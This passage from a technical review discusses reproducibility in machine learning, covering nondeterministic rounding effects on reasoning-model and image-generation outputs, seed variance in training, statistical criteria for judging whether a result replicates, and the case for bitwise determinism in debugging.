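On AIME'24, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, one reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 setups in bf16 and zero in fp32. If each answer had an independent 50% chance of being correct, the standard deviation would be about 9.1 points. The other reasoning model's standard deviation in bf16 was 4.60 points. With only 12 setups, these are rough estimates.

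The same model's score on the 500 questions of MATH500 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in bf16, although the text of more than 90% of its answers differed between setups. In fp32, 2.2% of the answers differed. Most of the changes in wording therefore did not affect whether the final answer was right, or their effects cancelled out in the score.

Rounding differences can also change the length of a model's answers. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer and the ordinary models up to 2,048. The ordinary models' scores on AIME'24 had standard deviations of 1.71 and 1.92 points in bf16, but the length of their answers to a given question varied by only 119 to 211 tokens, against more than 9,000 for the reasoning models. A study of how briefly a model can reason may therefore report lengths that are hard to reproduce, even when its accuracy figures are stable.

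Evaluators often let the model choose tokens at random and average over several attempts. With 16 attempts per question in bf16, the first reasoning model's AIME'24 average had a standard deviation of 1.72 points between setups. With 64 attempts, it was 0.37 in bf16 and 0.74 in fp32, so at that level ordinary sampling noise seems to matter at least as much as the number format. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging over many attempts or, for a single run at temperature zero, computing in fp32, which doubles the memory and time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. With it, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between setups, and memory use was 34% lower than with full fp32.

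These figures show how much a score can depend on details such as batch size. They don't measure how much scores vary when someone reruns a test on one machine, because all 12 setups were different.

### Images from a fixed seed

People who generate images often share a prompt and a seed and expect others to get the same picture. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested that expectation in November 2026 with six models and three types of GPU. They generated each image alone and again in a batch with other prompts, then repeated both runs. Every exact repeat matched bit for bit, but nearly every batched image differed from the one generated alone.

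The size of the change depended heavily on the model. *Diffusion models* start from noise and refine the whole image in steps, while *autoregressive models* generate it as a sequence of tokens. The table gives the average similarity, over sets of 100 prompts, between the image generated in a batch and the image generated alone, where 1 means identical.

| Model | Type | Number format | Similarity |
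|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | Diffusion | bf16 | 1.000 (every image identical) |
| FLUX 3 Klein | Diffusion | bf16 | 0.999 |
| SDXL | Diffusion | bf16 | 0.876 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Diffusion | bf16 | 0.875 |
| HiDream-O1 | Diffusion | fp8, an 8-bit format | 0.686 |
| Emu3.5 | Autoregressive | bf16 | 0.598 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Autoregressive | bf16 | 0.418 |

Conde and colleagues hypothesise that autoregressive models are affected most because one changed token alters the context for all later ones, as in text. The figure they emphasise for Janus-Pro, 0.229, comes from only ten prompts. Many of the prompts ask for stripes, grids and digits, which the team chose because they reveal small numerical changes, so everyday pictures may change less.

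The team judged most batched images to be different but equally valid, so a low similarity doesn't mean a worse picture. The exceptions were mainly images with digits and text. For example, Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when the image was generated alone, but with wrong or corrupted digits when it was generated in a batch.

### Different mistakes, similar quality

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that when two networks disagree on a tenth of all images, usually neither is better. He trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation was 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

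Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some runs had produced truly better networks, those networks should have done well on both halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, so their advantage was largely specific to the images in the first half.

The reason is that the networks make their mistakes almost independently. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% got one difficult image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two were unrelated, 21.97% should have got both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. For a test set of $n$ images, the variance of the score between runs splits into two parts:

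$$\text{variance of test score} = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\cdot\text{variance of true accuracy} + \tfrac{1}{n}\cdot\text{average variance per image}$$

True accuracy here means accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. The second part shrinks as the test set grows. Jordan estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.033 points, so its variation accounted for about a twentieth of the variance in the test score.

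For tasks with two classes, he also proved a simple approximation. It assumes that the networks' votes are well calibrated, so that among images that 30% of networks call a cat, 30% really are cats. If true accuracy hardly varies, then

$$\text{variance of test score} \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

This formula can serve as a rough check on the earlier studies, although their tasks had more than two classes. Summers and Dinneen's networks had an error rate of 10% on 10,000 images, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points. They measured 0.21 to 0.26. Pham's WRN-28-10 had an error rate of about 21% on 2,500 images, for which the formula gives 0.65 points, and the measured value was 0.7. The formula fits less well on ImageNet, where it gives 0.17 points for Summers and Dinneen's network and they measured 0.10. Much of the spread in fixed-seed accuracy could therefore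 come from the limited size of the test sets.

Jordan found exceptions. Networks trained for only 4 passes through the training data instead of 64 differed in true accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Some fine-tuned language models also differed, with a standard deviation over 1,000 runs each of 0.21 points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.08 for the larger one. Real differences also appeared when the test images were unlike the training images. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs varied by 0.034 points on similar photographs but by 0.257 on sketches.

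### Which results are exposed

A score from a single run can mislead because nobody can tell from it whether the run was typical. In Pham's fixed-seed runs, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%, so comparing one run of each could have wrongly ranked ResNet38 higher.

Small test sets make this worse. Jordan's approximation gives the following for a two-class task with an error rate of 20%, even if all runs produce equally good models:

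| Test items | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 |

Results for subgroups have the same problem because a large test set can contain very few examples of each group. WRN-28-10's test set had 21 pictures of camels. Among the 16 runs with the same seed, one network classified 8 of them correctly and another 19. Pham and colleagues report a standard deviation as high as 16.3 points for a single class of this network, while independent mistakes on 21 images could account for at most 10.9. The excess may arise because the class was the most extreme of a hundred, or because some networks label images as camels more readily than others. Jordan's result doesn't rule out the second explanation, since a network can gain on one class what it loses on another and keep the same overall accuracy.

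Fairness measures often compare error rates between groups of people, so noise in the smallest group's error rate carries over to them. For groups of 2,000 and 100 people, both with an error rate of 20%, the formula gives standard deviations of 0.7 and 3.2 percentage points, so the gap between the two rates has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Qian, Pham and colleagues followed up their accuracy study with *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), which examines how fairness measures differ between training runs with the same seed. Others have studied the effect of changing the seed. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes work by Sellam and colleagues, who trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their seeds and found significant variation in fairness. It also describes a study of clinical texts by Amir and colleagues, in which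 methods for reducing bias showed no statistically significant improvement once the researchers allowed for variation between runs.

Long generations are also vulnerable because every extra token is another chance for a near-tie to flip. Averaging over many questions or attempts can make the score more stable, but it can't recover a particular answer. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) notes that exact replay can matter for audit trails and for records of a model's result on each test item. For such records, two models with equal average accuracy are not interchangeable.

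## Statistical reproducibility of a conclusion

A conclusion is statistically reproducible if a fresh sample of runs would probably support it too. Most machine-learning papers make a general claim, such as that method A trains better classifiers than method B, and the runs they report are only a sample of those that could have tested it. An auditor, by contrast, may need the exact answers that one model gave.

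### What a fresh sample has to change

Write $S_A(\xi)$ for method A's score in one complete run. The symbol $\xi$ stands for everything in the run that depends on chance or on an arbitrary choice, such as the starting weights and the data split. "A beats B" then usually means

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[S_A(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}[S_B(\xi)] > 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the values $\xi$ could have taken. Researchers can't run them all, so they estimate $\Delta$ from a few runs and apply a rule, for example that A wins if the 95% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies above zero. If new sets of runs would give the same verdict 95 times in 100, the conclusion is highly reproducible. At 55 times in 100, it is barely better than a coin toss.

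The claim determines which parts of $\xi$ have to change. Researchers often overlook one part, *tuning*, which is the search for good settings such as the step size. This search can produce different settings each time.

| Claim | What to draw afresh |
|---|---|
| This trained model scores higher than that one on these 500 questions | The models' answers, if they choose tokens at random |
| It scores higher on questions of this kind | The questions too |
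| Method A trains better models than B on this dataset, with these settings | Seeds for the starting weights, data order and dropout |
| A does so on any data of this kind | Data splits as well |
| A does so when both methods are well tuned | The tuning as well |
| A does so for image classification in general | Whole datasets |

Training with ten seeds on one fixed split provides evidence for the third row of the table, but a paper that reports such an experiment often states its conclusion as if the last row had been tested.

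Statistical reproducibility, unlike the ACM's "reproducibility", doesn't depend on who reruns the experiment. The original researchers can test it by training with new seeds, but another laboratory that runs their script with the stored seed hasn't tested it. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, call such a rerun "external repeatability" if nobody also checks that the experiment is correct. They think it adds little trust beyond what the original researchers' own rerun provides.

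### Five runs of each method

Suppose a team trains each method five times with different seeds and gets these accuracies (invented, in percent):

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 91.8 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Method B | 91.6 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 91.9 |

A is ahead by 0.2 points on average. Each row has a variance of 0.225, so the standard error of the difference is

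$$\sqrt{\frac{0.225}{5} + \frac{0.225}{5}} = 0.3$$

For samples of this size, a 95% t-interval extends 2.31 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about −0.5 to 0.9. The scores are therefore compatible with A being almost a point better and with B being about half a point better.

Suppose the team had trained each method only once, with a fixed seed for each. A would have been ahead by 1.4 points if those runs had been A's fifth and B's fourth, but behind by 1.0 if they had been A's fourth and B's fifth. On a bitwise repeatable setup, rerunning either comparison would give the same result every time.

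A wins 15 of the 25 possible pairings of one run of A with one run of B, or 60 percent. If that rate also holds for new runs, two independent single-run comparisons would have the same winner only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Averaging over more runs helps, but if the gap and the spread stayed the same, the team would need about 45 runs of each method before the interval excluded zero.

This calculation treats all ten runs as independent. In the table, A beats B by exactly 0.2 in every column. If each column were a data split that both methods shared, the team should analyse the five differences instead, and the evidence for A would be much stronger. Real differences would never be so uniform, but pairing often removes noise, because an unusually hard split lowers both scores. Giving two different networks the same seed number removes much less noise, because the networks use the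 random draws differently.

### Changed numbers, same conclusion

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, divides the result of an experiment into three parts. The *outcome* is what the program produces, such as a label for every test image. The *analysis* is what researchers compute from the outcome, such as a table of error rates. The *interpretation* is the conclusion they draw. A repeat experiment is

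- *outcome reproducible* if it produces the same outcome
- *analysis reproducible* if the outcome differs but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation
- *interpretation reproducible* if both the outcome and the analysis differ but the conclusion is the same

In the earlier example of two image classifiers, B's reported accuracy fell from 90% to 89% in the second run, but A still beat B, so the conclusion held. Gundersen's definitions don't specify whether "the same analysis" means the same calculation or the same numbers, so this could count as either analysis or interpretation reproducibility.

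*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (Semmelrock, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2023) cites a case from image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object. Repeated training gave slightly different scores, but the differences were not statistically significant and the findings held.

Bertrand and colleagues define reproducibility more strictly than Gundersen, who requires only the conclusion to be the same. They require independent researchers to obtain "identical results and scientific conclusions" with the same data, code and environment, so a changed accuracy figure is a failure even if the conclusion holds.

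Gundersen also classifies experiments by what the second team had to work from: the text alone (R1), text and code (R2), text and data (R3), or all three (R4). When the original team shares less, the second team has to build more, so a result that still holds is more general. He sees "little if any value" in having someone else run the same program on the same hardware. He adds that repeating an experiment can increase trust only in that experiment's result, and that strengthening the underlying hypothesis takes a new and different experiment.

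His scheme compares one original experiment with one repeat, so it is a weak test when the gap between A and B is small. If A and B are equally good and the first experiment happens to favour A, an independent second one will agree half the time. Statistical reproducibility therefore also requires an estimate of how often the conclusion would hold across repeats.

### Early evidence: seeds and rankings, 2017 to 2022

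The problem first drew wide attention in reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the TRPO algorithm ten times to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two groups differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), so a reader who thought they were different algorithms would have concluded that one was better.

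That p-value is hard to take literally, because a random split of interchangeable runs should produce one so small only about once in 600 tries. The split may have been an unlucky one among the 126 possible, or the test, which averages over all of training, may overstate the evidence. The experiment shows that five runs can mislead badly, but it doesn't show how often. At the time, papers commonly averaged fewer than five runs, or reported only the best few.

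Changing the task had an even clearer effect. Of four algorithms, DDPG came first and TRPO last on HalfCheetah, but they swapped places on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The results also depended on the code. Three implementations of TRPO with the same network design averaged 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 points on Hopper.

Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, extended the argument to image classification. They describe a researcher who ranks several networks, trains them again and finds that a different one performs best. The usual remedy is to fix the random seed, which makes the ranking repeatable, but the ranking may hold only for that seed.

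To measure the risk, they trained ten network designs on six datasets with ten seeds each. They then picked one run of each design at random and ranked the designs, repeating this 1,000 times. The rankings changed often, especially on easy datasets such as handwritten digits, where most designs score nearly the same. The rankings were more stable on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes. A single seed can therefore give the right ranking, but researchers can't know whether it has without trying others.

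Some conclusions held up well. The larger of two VGG networks beat the smaller on every dataset, but larger ResNets did not outperform smaller ones. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the experiment after tuning the settings for each design, and the scores overlapped about as much as before, so poor tuning did not explain the instability. But they kept the data splits fixed and tuned each design only once per dataset, which left out two sources of variation.

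They distinguish between a design and a trained *instance* of it. A company deploying a classifier wants the best instance and has no reason to care whether its seed was typical. A scientific claim is normally about the design. They also defend exploratory work that doesn't meet this standard. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a technique for rescaling values inside a network, gave too little evidence to establish its explanation of why the technique worked. Other researchers later confirmed that the technique helps large networks but rejected the explanation.

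### Which variation to include

Bouthillier and a larger team measured the missing sources of variation in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They studied five tasks, including image classification, language understanding and predicting how protein fragments bind. For each source of randomness in training, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. They also repeated the whole tuning process 20 times for each of several tuning methods. On average, tuning caused about as much variation as the starting weights. The total variation was about as large as the typical published improvement on the same tasks.

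The ideal experiment would tune again for every run. Researchers usually tune once and then change the seed, so all their runs share whatever luck the tuning had. If $v$ is the variance of one run's score and $\rho$ the average correlation between runs that share such choices, the variance of an average over $k$ runs is

$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho v$$

The first part shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho v$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, even a thousand runs leave about half the variance of a single run, about the same as two independent runs would.

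This is close to what the team measured. Changing only the starting weights, the usual practice, never made the average more accurate than about two ideal runs would, however many runs they added. Changing everything except the tuning made it as accurate as between 2 and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal method. Adding variation made the average more accurate without extra computing because the runs had less in common.

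The team also simulated how often different decision rules give the wrong answer. Comparing one run of each method produced a winner in about 10 percent of cases where neither was better, and missed about 75 percent of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gap as large as a typical published improvement reduced false positives to less than 5 percent but missed about 90 percent of real improvements, mainly because the required gap was not adjusted for the precision of a 50-run average.

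"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends estimating the probability that algorithm A beats algorithm B in a single paired run. A is judged better if the whole confidence interval for this probability lies above 50 percent and its upper end exceeds 75 percent. The 75 percent threshold is a convention that each research community is meant to set for itself. In the paper's simulations, this rule gave about 5 percent false alarms and missed about 30 percent of improvements.

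### Lucky seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 random seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points. Picard notes that the computer-vision community would widely consider a gap of that size significant enough to publish. The gap was about 0.5 points on the larger ImageNet dataset, where training started from pretrained networks and used 50 seeds per network.

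Bertrand and colleagues cite the nearly two-point gap as a worst case. A gap of about that size is expected if the scores follow a bell curve, because the best and worst of 10,000 draws should then be about 7.7 standard deviations apart, which here is 1.8 points. Two seeds picked at random would typically differ by only 0.26 points.

Lucky seeds are a problem mainly when someone selects for them. Picking the best of ten seeds would gain about 0.35 points on average. Picard worries that researchers do this without noticing. Each time they adjust a model, they also draw a new random outcome, so keeping the version that scores best partly selects for luck. Reviewers who favour high scores select for it again. Picard did not measure how often this happens in published work and explicitly denies that all recent results are due to luck.

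Picard concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan later found the opposite for ordinary image classifiers: a seed's advantage on one set of test images doesn't carry over to others. Jordan's formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 points for Picard's classifier from the size of the test set alone, almost exactly what Picard measured. A paper that chooses a seed by its test-set score may therefore report a gain that disappears on new images.

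Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues instead that researchers should tune the seed like any other setting, because large pretrained language models can be quite sensitive to it. Tuning the seed makes sense for someone who needs one good model and selects it on data kept apart from the final test. It is also more promising for models such as the larger version of BERT, whose runs Jordan found to differ in true accuracy by about two points. It doesn't show whether one method is generally better than another.

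Bethard considers it risky to use a single fixed seed for the sake of replicability, or to compare methods using scores from runs that differ only in the seed. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers he examined contained risky uses of seeds.

### Reasoning models and thirty questions

Language models brought the problem back in a new form, because the same trained model can answer the same question differently each time. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each on three sets of mathematics problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure looks more like a range, since the score on a 30-question test such as AIME'24 can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points if the answers are independent. Scores are still unstable, because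 a single question on that test is worth 3.3 points.

Papers introducing reasoning models had tested them with as few as one attempt per question or as many as 64, and with different temperatures and testing software. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models under common conditions. On the small math-contest benchmarks, they averaged at least ten runs, the minimum they recommend. Many of the reported gains shrank, and reinforcement learning brought little or no statistically significant improvement to small models already trained on a larger model's worked solutions.

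They illustrate this by showing that the gains fall within the range of the base model's scores across seeds. That comparison alone would be too strict a test. An average of 16 runs varies only a quarter as much as a single run, so a gain smaller than the spread of single runs can still be real. The retest is better evidence because it compares averages directly.

Some conclusions held up. Reinforcement learning improved models that hadn't had this earlier training, and training on worked solutions gave consistent gains across benchmarks. But models trained with reinforcement learning did markedly worse on AIME'25, a newer contest. More runs of AIME'24 could not have revealed this, because they would have used the same questions.

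### More runs or more questions

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) distinguishes drawing new answers to the same questions from drawing new questions. It tested language models on 99 programming problems, with five runs on each. A common shortcut treats the 495 results as independent. For a claim about these 99 problems, the interval is typically 1.96 times too wide, because the shortcut counts differences in difficulty as noise. For a claim about new problems of the same kind, it is typically 2.05 times too narrow, because five attempts at one problem provide much less information than one attempt at each of five problems.

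For a typical model in the study, about 74 percent of the variance came from differences between problems and 26 percent from differences between runs. With $N$ problems and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is then proportional to

$$\frac{0.74}{N} + \frac{0.26}{NR}$$

for a claim about new problems. Going from one run to infinitely many removes only the second part and narrows the interval by about 14 percent. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29 percent. With intervals suited to new problems, all but one of the models could have ranked anywhere within a span of two to four places.

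Other 2026 evaluations also use repeated runs, and many of their broad conclusions hold across runs while close rankings do not. *When Elo Lies* (2026) ran language models three times on the same programming contests and gave them chess-style ratings. MiniMax-M2 scored 1832, 1503 and 1483. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 1365 in the first run to 1580 in the third, so it was far behind MiniMax-M2 in the first run and ahead of it in the third. Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948 and scored higher than MiniMax-M2 every time.

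*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests whether language models can operate particle-physics software. Ten model setups each attempted its 28 main tasks five times. In 231 of the 280 combinations of setup and task, the model passed every time or failed every time. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a typical standard deviation of only 0.013. The paper concludes that the effect of the software interface, its main finding, is too large to be run-to-run variation, but that setups separated by one or two passes can't be ranked reliably.

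The number of runs can also shift a score in one direction. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) measures how closely models' associations with abstract concepts match those of people. For one model, averaging 10 runs gave a correlation of 0.309, and averaging 100 gave 0.322. Two models are therefore comparable only if both had the same number of runs. According to the study, its ranking should be stable because the shift should be similar for every model, but it reports the 100-run test for only one.

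*MARO* (2026), a November study of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, uses paired comparisons and repeated runs. It compares systems question by question, so that hard questions count equally against each system, and generates every set of answers three times to see whether the differences persist.

### Deciding whether a repeat succeeded

After a second experiment, researchers have to decide whether its result agrees with the first. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, found 50 measures of reproducibility used or discussed across the sciences. Of the 49 large replication projects they reviewed, 35 compared effect sizes and 32 checked whether statistical significance agreed. Most used more than one measure. They conclude that no single measure is best because each suits a different question.

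This choice can change whether a conclusion counts as reproduced. Suppose A had led by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7, in an earlier experiment that also had five seeds per method and a standard error of 0.3. The five-run comparison above is the repeat, with a difference of 0.2 and an interval from −0.5 to 0.9.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign | Success | A is ahead both times |
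| Both significant in the same direction | Failure | The second interval includes zero |
| Overlapping intervals | Success | They share the range from 0.3 to 0.9 |
| First estimate inside the second interval | Failure | 1.0 is above 0.9 |
| Second estimate inside the prediction interval | Success | 0.2 lies between about 0.0 and 2.0 |
| Equivalence within 0.5 points | Failure | The estimates differ by 0.8 |

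The *prediction interval* is the range in which the result of a repeat experiment should fall if both experiments measure the same effect. It is wider than the first experiment's confidence interval because the repeat has its own sampling error.

Agreement in sign is the easiest criterion to meet by chance. It also doesn't depend on the size of the difference, so a repeat in which a one-point gain shrank to a hundredth of a point would pass. Requiring significance in both the original and the repeat is more demanding, but a repeat with too few runs can fail even if it finds exactly the same difference as the original.

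Noisy experiments have wide intervals, which overlap easily, so poor data make the overlap criterion easier to meet. They make an equivalence test harder to pass, because it requires evidence that the two results differ by less than a chosen margin. In the example, the difference between the experiments is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.42, which is too imprecise to show either that the results conflict or that they agree to within half a point. The *correspondence test*, which combines a test for difference with a test for equivalence, classifies such cases as indeterminate.

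A claim that two methods perform equally well needs the same care. Two small experiments that both find "no significant difference" may both be too small to detect one. The ten scores in the five-run example show, at the usual 5 percent level, that A and B are within one point of each other, but not that they are within half a point. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the scores, based on how large a difference would matter in practice.

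Combining the experiments can be more informative about whether A beats B than asking whether the second confirmed the first. Nine of the projects in the review combined results in this way. Here the two estimates average 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 1.05. Together they still favour A, although the repeat alone was inconclusive and the gain looks smaller than it did at first. If the first team published its result only because the gap was so large, even 0.6 is probably too high, and the repeat gives the less biased estimate.

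## The argument that debugging needs identical runs

An average over many runs shows how well a method works, but researchers can't use it to find out why one run went wrong. David Hill's group wants bitwise repeatability mainly so that researchers can explain such failures. Bertrand and colleagues call it essential for effective debugging, and argue that researchers who can't debug their experiments properly can't do rigorous science. Antunes and Hill compare the computer to a laboratory instrument and want it to get the same quality checks that physicists and biologists give their instruments.

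The argument has three premises:

1. To find a fault, a programmer has to recreate the failure.
2. To recreate the failure, the programmer needs the program to run identically.
3. Code that nobody can debug properly can't support rigorous science.

If all three hold, a program without bitwise repeatability can't support rigorous science.

### One run at 74 percent

Bertrand and colleagues give the example of a researcher who trains a neural network several times with random shuffling, initialisation and dropout. Most runs reach 91 to 94 percent accuracy on the test data, but one reaches only 74. Because computers are deterministic, they argue, one of the random elements must be responsible, and the researcher can't isolate it without repeating the run under controlled conditions.

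That leaves out some possible causes, such as threads finishing in a different order or a chip malfunctioning. An exact replay helps to separate these from the random draws. If the researcher ran the original in a deterministic mode and saved the states of its random-number generators, a replay should give 74 percent again. If it gives 92 percent, something outside the recorded conditions contributed to the difference. The researcher has to switch on the deterministic mode before the failure happens, because switching it on afterwards changes the order of additions and may make the failure disappear.

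Once the replay fails in the same way, the researcher can change one random element and keep the other two fixed. Each element needs its own generator, because with a shared one, a new seed for the starting weights would also change the shuffling and the dropout. The table shows what the researcher might find under three explanations (the numbers are invented).

| What changes from the failed run | Bad starting weights | Bad combination of weights and shuffling | Failure that depends on exact rounding |
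|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Shuffling | 74% | 92% | 92% |
| Initialisation | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Dropout | 74% | 74% | 92% |
| One bit of one weight | 74% | 74% | 92% |

If the starting weights alone caused the failure, only new weights restore the accuracy. If those weights fail only with a particular order of examples, changing either the weights or the order restores it, and neither is the cause by itself. To find such interactions, the researcher can take each of the three elements from either the failed run or a good one and test all eight combinations. Each replacement also needs several fresh draws, since a single draw could happen to give poor results too.

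The bottom row is a control that Bertrand and colleagues don't mention. It is worth including because Summers and Dinneen found that even a one-bit change can alter the final accuracy. If such a change also fixes the failed run, the researcher has learned very little from seeing new shuffling fix it. Testing a repair has the same problem, because a repair that happens to change the rounding could bring the run back to 92 percent without fixing the real fault.

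Exact replay is still valuable when a failure is so fragile that nothing else will reproduce it. The researcher can save the weights and gradients at every update of the replay and look for the first update where something goes wrong, such as a gradient suddenly becoming enormous.

### Common faults and rare ones

Identical execution isn't always necessary to recreate a failure. If bad starting weights caused the failure, a rerun with the same weights will probably fail again even if the rounding differs. A fault that occurs in half of all runs is also easy to catch, since it has a 97 percent chance of occurring at least once in five runs.

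Rare faults take many more runs to debug. If a fault shows up in one run in a hundred, a programmer needs 299 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. After a repair, the programmer needs 299 clean runs to rule out the old failure rate with the same confidence. Exact replay lets the programmer study a failed run as often as necessary.

So the second premise is too strong as a general rule, but it is nearly true for rare failures in long runs. The first premise also has exceptions, because a programmer can find some faults by reading the code or examining a log from the failed run.

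### Debugging through noise

Suppose a team suspects that a recent edit has lowered a model's accuracy. Without repeatable runs, it has to train both versions many times and compare the averages. If accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the number of runs each version needs to reveal a loss of $\delta$ is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss if it is real. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a loss of 0.5 points takes about 16 runs per version. Detecting a loss of 0.1 points takes about 392, because detecting a loss one fifth as large requires 25 times as many runs.

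With bitwise repeatability, a programmer can check an edit that shouldn't change the results, such as tidying up a function, by running the old and new versions once each under the same conditions and comparing the results bit by bit. Belding's *Numerical Replication of Computer Simulations* recommends exact reruns for this kind of check, which programmers call regression testing. For the largest network in Chen and colleagues' tests, 392 ordinary runs of each version would take about 5,500 hours, while one pair of the slower repeatable runs would take 30 hours. The programmer could often stop far sooner, because many faults change the bits within the first few updates.

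An exact comparison also helps to find the edit that changed the output. If the output changed somewhere in a series of 1,000 edits that should have left it alone, the programmer can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the first change, and repeat. This search takes about ten comparisons.

This method can flag harmless changes, such as adding the same numbers in a different order. It can also miss bugs, because a match shows only that the edit made no difference to that run. The edit may still break a part of the program that the run didn't use, and both versions may contain the same older bug. When an edit is supposed to change the output, as with a new training method, the bits will differ anyway, and the team must still average over many runs to learn whether accuracy has improved.

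### Eighteen bugs in PyTorch

Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam (2021), in *The Challenge of Reproducible ML*, tried to measure how bugs in PyTorch affect the models trained with it. They collected 737 bugs from the release notes and looked for ones that could affect training without crashing it. Many old versions wouldn't build or run properly, which left 18 bugs to analyse. For each bug, the team trained an image classifier about 50 times on the last version with the bug and about 50 times on the version that fixed it. Every run for the same bug used the same seed.

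Only one bug made a statistically significant difference, and it was in code for a different type of network. Eighteen tests at the 5 percent level produce about one false positive on average, so the team reasonably treated this result as an outlier.

The experiment could easily have missed small effects. Accuracy and the other scores still had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.51 points, because the team fixed the seeds but not every source of rounding differences. By the formula above, 50 runs per version can reliably detect only losses of at least 0.1 to 0.3 points, depending on the bug. The result also doesn't show whether the classifier ever ran the faulty code. Bitwise repeatability could have helped answer that with one pair of runs per bug, since identical bits throughout training would have meant the bug made no difference to that run.

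Three more bugs appeared to have a significant effect, but the team excluded them because the versions with and without the bug had trained from different seeds. Abrupt shutdowns had erased the saved seeds. Comparing fifty runs from one seed with fifty from another can partly measure the difference between the seeds, even when the sample looks large.

PyTorch contained all 18 bugs in the study while researchers were using it, and the experiment found no good evidence that any of them affected accuracy. A program can therefore contain bugs and still support a sound conclusion, contrary to the premise that undebugged code can't support rigorous science. But thousands of people use PyTorch and report its faults, and a researcher's own script, which perhaps one person has read, may well contain worse ones.

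### Faulty chips and compilers

Companies that train large models value determinism for much the same reasons as Hill's group. DeepSeek describes deterministic training as highly beneficial for debugging hardware and software. When the training error suddenly spikes, determinism makes it easier for researchers to find the numerical cause and improve the model's design. DeepSeek also checks whether new kernels produce bit-identical results. Its engineers write many of them in TileLang, a programming language for GPU kernels, and made TileLang's compiler follow the same simplification rules as Nvidia's. A new kernel's output can then match that of a trusted hand-written kernel exactly, so any mismatch deserves a closer look. These are an engineering team's reasons, and they don't include a measurement of how much debugging time determinism saved.

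Exact agreement is most clearly useful for finding hardware faults. A defective chip can occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error, which is called *silent data corruption*. Because healthy GPUs of the same model can give identical bits, engineers can run one training step deterministically on two chips and compare the results. If the results differ, running the step on a third chip can show which of the two is probably defective. Without determinism, healthy chips would also give slightly different results, and a small corruption would be hard to tell from ordinary rounding.

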